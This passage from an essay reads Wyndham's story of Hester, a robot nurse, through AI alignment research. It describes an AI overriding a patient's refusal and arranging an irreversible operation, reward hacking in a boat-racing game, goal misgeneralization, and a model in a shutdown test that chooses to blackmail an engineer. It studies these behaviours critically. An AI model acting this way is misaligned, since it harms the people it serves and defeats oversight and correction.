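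But Janet also says that she would rather die than go on so feebly, and Hester tells her not to think about dying. A literal-minded machine would have no reason to ignore that remark but act on her wish to be strong. Hester chooses between the two wishes based on what she thinks is good for Janet. Her model can also refuse orders, so she is much less likely than an ordinary robot to take someone too literally. George hasn't asked for anything when Hester starts arranging his operation.

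### Misspecified value

A misspecified value is a goal that the designers wrote down wrongly or incompletely, and that the machine follows as written. Christian gives a real example from 2016, when Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was training a system to play a boat-racing game. Laps and track position were awkward to encode, so he rewarded the system for scoring points and expected this to produce good racing. Instead, the boat left the course for a harbour where bonus items kept reappearing, and circled there collecting them.

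The boat also took instructions literally, but they were its designer's instructions. A user can often correct a literal servant by speaking more carefully, but careful wording from Janet would not have changed what the circuit counted as a benefit.

On this diagnosis, Hester's makers wanted good nursing but wrote down something like "reduce the patient's suffering", which left out how much a person values her own body. The circuit could then cause harm without malfunctioning. The hospital robots' cooperation supports this, since one faulty robot would be unlikely to get so much help. But the others may have the same kind of circuit, in which case their agreement shows only that the problem isn't unique to Hester.

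Christian also describes how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, and she began making him drink water so that she could earn more. A nurse rewarded for every act of relief would have a similar reason to keep Janet ill. Hester instead tries to end the need for nursing. This suggests that her makers penalized suffering rather than rewarded helping, which fits her report that George's injuries "disturb" the circuit.

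The value may not be misspecified. Amodei could see at once that his boat wasn't racing, but nobody at the hospital complains about the operation. Perhaps the makers built exactly what they wanted, and the patients would have wanted something else. The circuit would then work as intended, and the mistake would be the makers'. Wyndham never shows the makers, so we can't tell from the story.

Designers have since found other ways to give a machine a goal. In inverse reinforcement learning, as Christian explains, the machine infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do. A robot of this kind could take people's reluctance to lose a limb as evidence that they value their limbs, which Hester does not do.

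However, a machine that adopted every want a person appeared to have would also help a compulsive gambler to gamble. Christian accepts that a carer must sometimes refuse, and suggests possible grounds for refusing, including the gratitude of the person's future self and some more objective idea of well-being. Hester could appeal to both, so neither would have stopped her.

### Goal misgeneralization

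A machine can also end up with the wrong goal even when its designers have rewarded the right thing. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend, because that goal and the intended one led to the same behavior in training.

The standard demonstration dates from 2022, when Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still jumped over obstacles competently but often went straight past the coin to the end of the level. The reward had been correct, but in training "get the coin" and "go to the end" had led to the same behaviour, and the agent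 had learned the second. When the researchers also moved the coin in some of the training levels, the agent became better at going for it.

Hester would be a case of this only if Wyndham had added that her makers trained the circuit on examples and rewarded it for nursing that respected patients' wishes. In those examples, relieving suffering would also have to coincide with respecting wishes, as it usually does, since most people in pain want it to stop. Hester could then have learned only to relieve suffering, and nobody would have noticed until she met a patient for whom the two conflicted.

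The text gives this reading a little support, since the suppliers adapted a nursing robot for housework and Hester is therefore working in new conditions. But the hospital robots are in the setting the model was built for, and they agree with her. Hester also says that robots were "designed", and the doctor mentions a specially developed circuit, not training. A misspecified value therefore fits the story as Wyndham wrote it better. However, today's AI systems learn from training, so a real Hester might well go wrong in the way the CoinRun agent did.

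### Hinton's AI mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and neural network pioneer, wants researchers to deliberately build something like compassion into AI. At a Las Vegas conference in August 2025, he said that any clever AI agent will soon try to stay alive and get more control. According to Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, he proposes giving AI "maternal instincts". The only case he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

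Hinton also told the conference that he wasn't sure how to do this technically, as Egan reported in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*. In an interview with Zhao (2025), he said that "we are the babies, and the AI is the mother", and argued that such an AI wouldn't drop its concern for people even if it could rewrite its own code, just as most mothers wouldn't choose to stop caring about their children. At an event described in the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, he said that a maternal AI could also protect people from systems that don't care about them.

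A baby controls its mother only in a limited sense. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides whether it needs milk or medicine, and it can't refuse a vaccination. When Hester picks Janet up and rocks her, she responds to Janet's distress in much the same way, with full attention but without giving Janet much say in her own care.

Human babies also grow up, and Christian thinks good care should both accept people as they are and help them stop needing it. In Forster's story, the machine-run society kills babies who look too strong to be happy in the life it offers. If Janet's operation works, Hester will have made her strong enough to do without a nurse, but only by replacing her body.

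Fei-Fei Li, an AI researcher and old friend of Hinton's, gave the reply most relevant to Janet. She told Egan that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly, and she called for AI that preserves "human dignity and human agency". Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI, preferred collaborative relationships between people and AI to trying to instill human values in AI.

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal care depends on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. An opinion piece on TechCentral.ie adds that a machine that only simulates caring may behave differently when its incentives change. *The anthropomorphization of AI and the concept of Buddhist compassion* lists robots' lack of intentions among the obstacles to making compassionate care robots for the elderly. These objections concern whether the care is real and will last, but Hester's care never falters, so answering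 them wouldn't help Janet.

Hinton could reasonably say that he worries more about extinction than about Janet's fate. He has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent, and an overbearing AI mother might be preferable to that risk. But not all mothers let their grown children make their own mistakes, so designers would have to decide which kind of "maternal" AI to build.

### Sympathy without approval

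Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives a more detailed account of what sympathy would do by itself. He thinks the brain learns partly from built-in reward signals, and he distinguishes two that most people would just call kindness. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to see a friend happy and unpleasant to see one suffer, while "Approval Reward" makes it pleasant when friends like us and credit us for helping them.

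According to Byrnes, sympathy gives people some motive to override the wishes of anyone who is unhappy. It could lead them to put the person into an experience machine (an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences) or slip a perfect antidepressant into the person's drink. He counts lobotomies as a historical example. Most people don't want to do such things, and he credits this to Approval Reward, which pushes the other way and is usually stronger.

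Hester behaves like someone with the first reward but not the second. Suffering disturbs her, but she doesn't seem to wonder whether Janet will resent the operation or what George will think of it. Byrnes also expects sympathetic but inattentive people to want for others what they would want for themselves, and Hester is certain she would rather be a robot.

Wyndham's robot behaves better than Byrnes's theory predicts in one respect, because she doesn't avoid her patient. People who find it unpleasant to see someone suffer can relieve their own discomfort by looking away instead of helping, and Byrnes thinks they often do. A real nursing robot penalized for the suffering it noticed could reduce the penalty by staying out of the sickroom.

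This is a theory about human brains, and Byrnes says the groups of neurons behind it are hypothetical. Adding a desire for approval also might not make a robot safe. A robot that wanted Janet's good opinion could ask her before operating, but it could also operate first and then persuade her to approve.

### Does trained compassion spread?

The doctor describes a circuit that protects the patient, but Hester's pity covers everyone. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tested whether something similar happens in a language model. They work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning and define compassion as creating welfare and avoiding harm, applied widely.

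The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model by current standards. They trained one version on about 3,000 invented documents, such as institutional reports, that linked concern for animals with good results and with being a helpful AI assistant. They trained another on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers. They then gave both versions a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare, marked by another AI model, and repeated the test after further training on ordinary material unrelated to animals.

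| Unrelated examples added afterwards | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The documents worked much better at first, but their advantage had nearly disappeared after 5,000 unrelated examples. The comparison is also uneven because the documents were far longer and gave the model about 27 times as much relevant text.

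Brazilek and Tidmarsh tested whether the compassion extended to people by comparing a model trained on the animal documents with one trained on documents about urban density. The animal documents never mentioned humans, but the model trained on them did better on a 15-question test that included compassion towards people (p = 0.007, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference). It still did better after ordinary training (p = 0.009). The animal documents had no significant effect on tests of power-seeking or willingness to accept correction.

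This is encouraging for anyone who worries that an AI might care about too few beings. However, the result comes from one small model, and the researchers haven't yet checked the AI marker against human experts or corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The animal test also leaves out what went wrong for Janet, since none of its 13 criteria covers whether the model would accept a refusal. That omission is understandable, because animals can't give formal consent. Hester would do well on reducing harm and on putting severe suffering first, but she would probably lose marks for epistemic humility.

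### Knowing a preference and acting on it

One could fairly object that current AI models are nothing like Hester. They have learned from a vast amount of human writing, including much about what people want done with their own bodies, and no single fixed circuit decides what they do. They also often behave well. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), a post adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, calls most current models "pretty well aligned", though its author remains very worried about future ones.

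But Hester has also learned what people want, and she doesn't act on it. AI models have shown the same gap between knowing and acting. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) quote a model that, in a fictional test, is about to be shut down and has learned of an engineer's affair. The model writes that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", then gives priority to its assigned goal. Its aim is less kind than Hester's, but like her it mentions the reason it should stop and continues anyway.

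Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of the company's Claude models. They first used thousands of examples that closely resembled the tests and showed the AI behaving properly. This cut misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning about its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more examples to about 1 per cent. But training on near-copies of the tests did little to improve the models' behaviour in separate audits.

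Training generalized better with another set of examples, in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The researchers got about the same improvement on the original tests with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. In the shutdown scenario, a model trained this way considered blackmail and rejected it. It said of the managers who had decided to replace it, "That's their right," while Hester never says anything similar about Janet.

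The results come mainly from older and smaller Claude models. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues had found that the most obvious kind of training also had the narrowest effect. A carer that had learned to respect refusals in conversation might still not respect one when arranging an operation.

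Hester says what she thinks of weak limbs before she sends Janet to hospital, but Janet misses the warning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A patient whose robot carer reasoned this way might get no warning at all.
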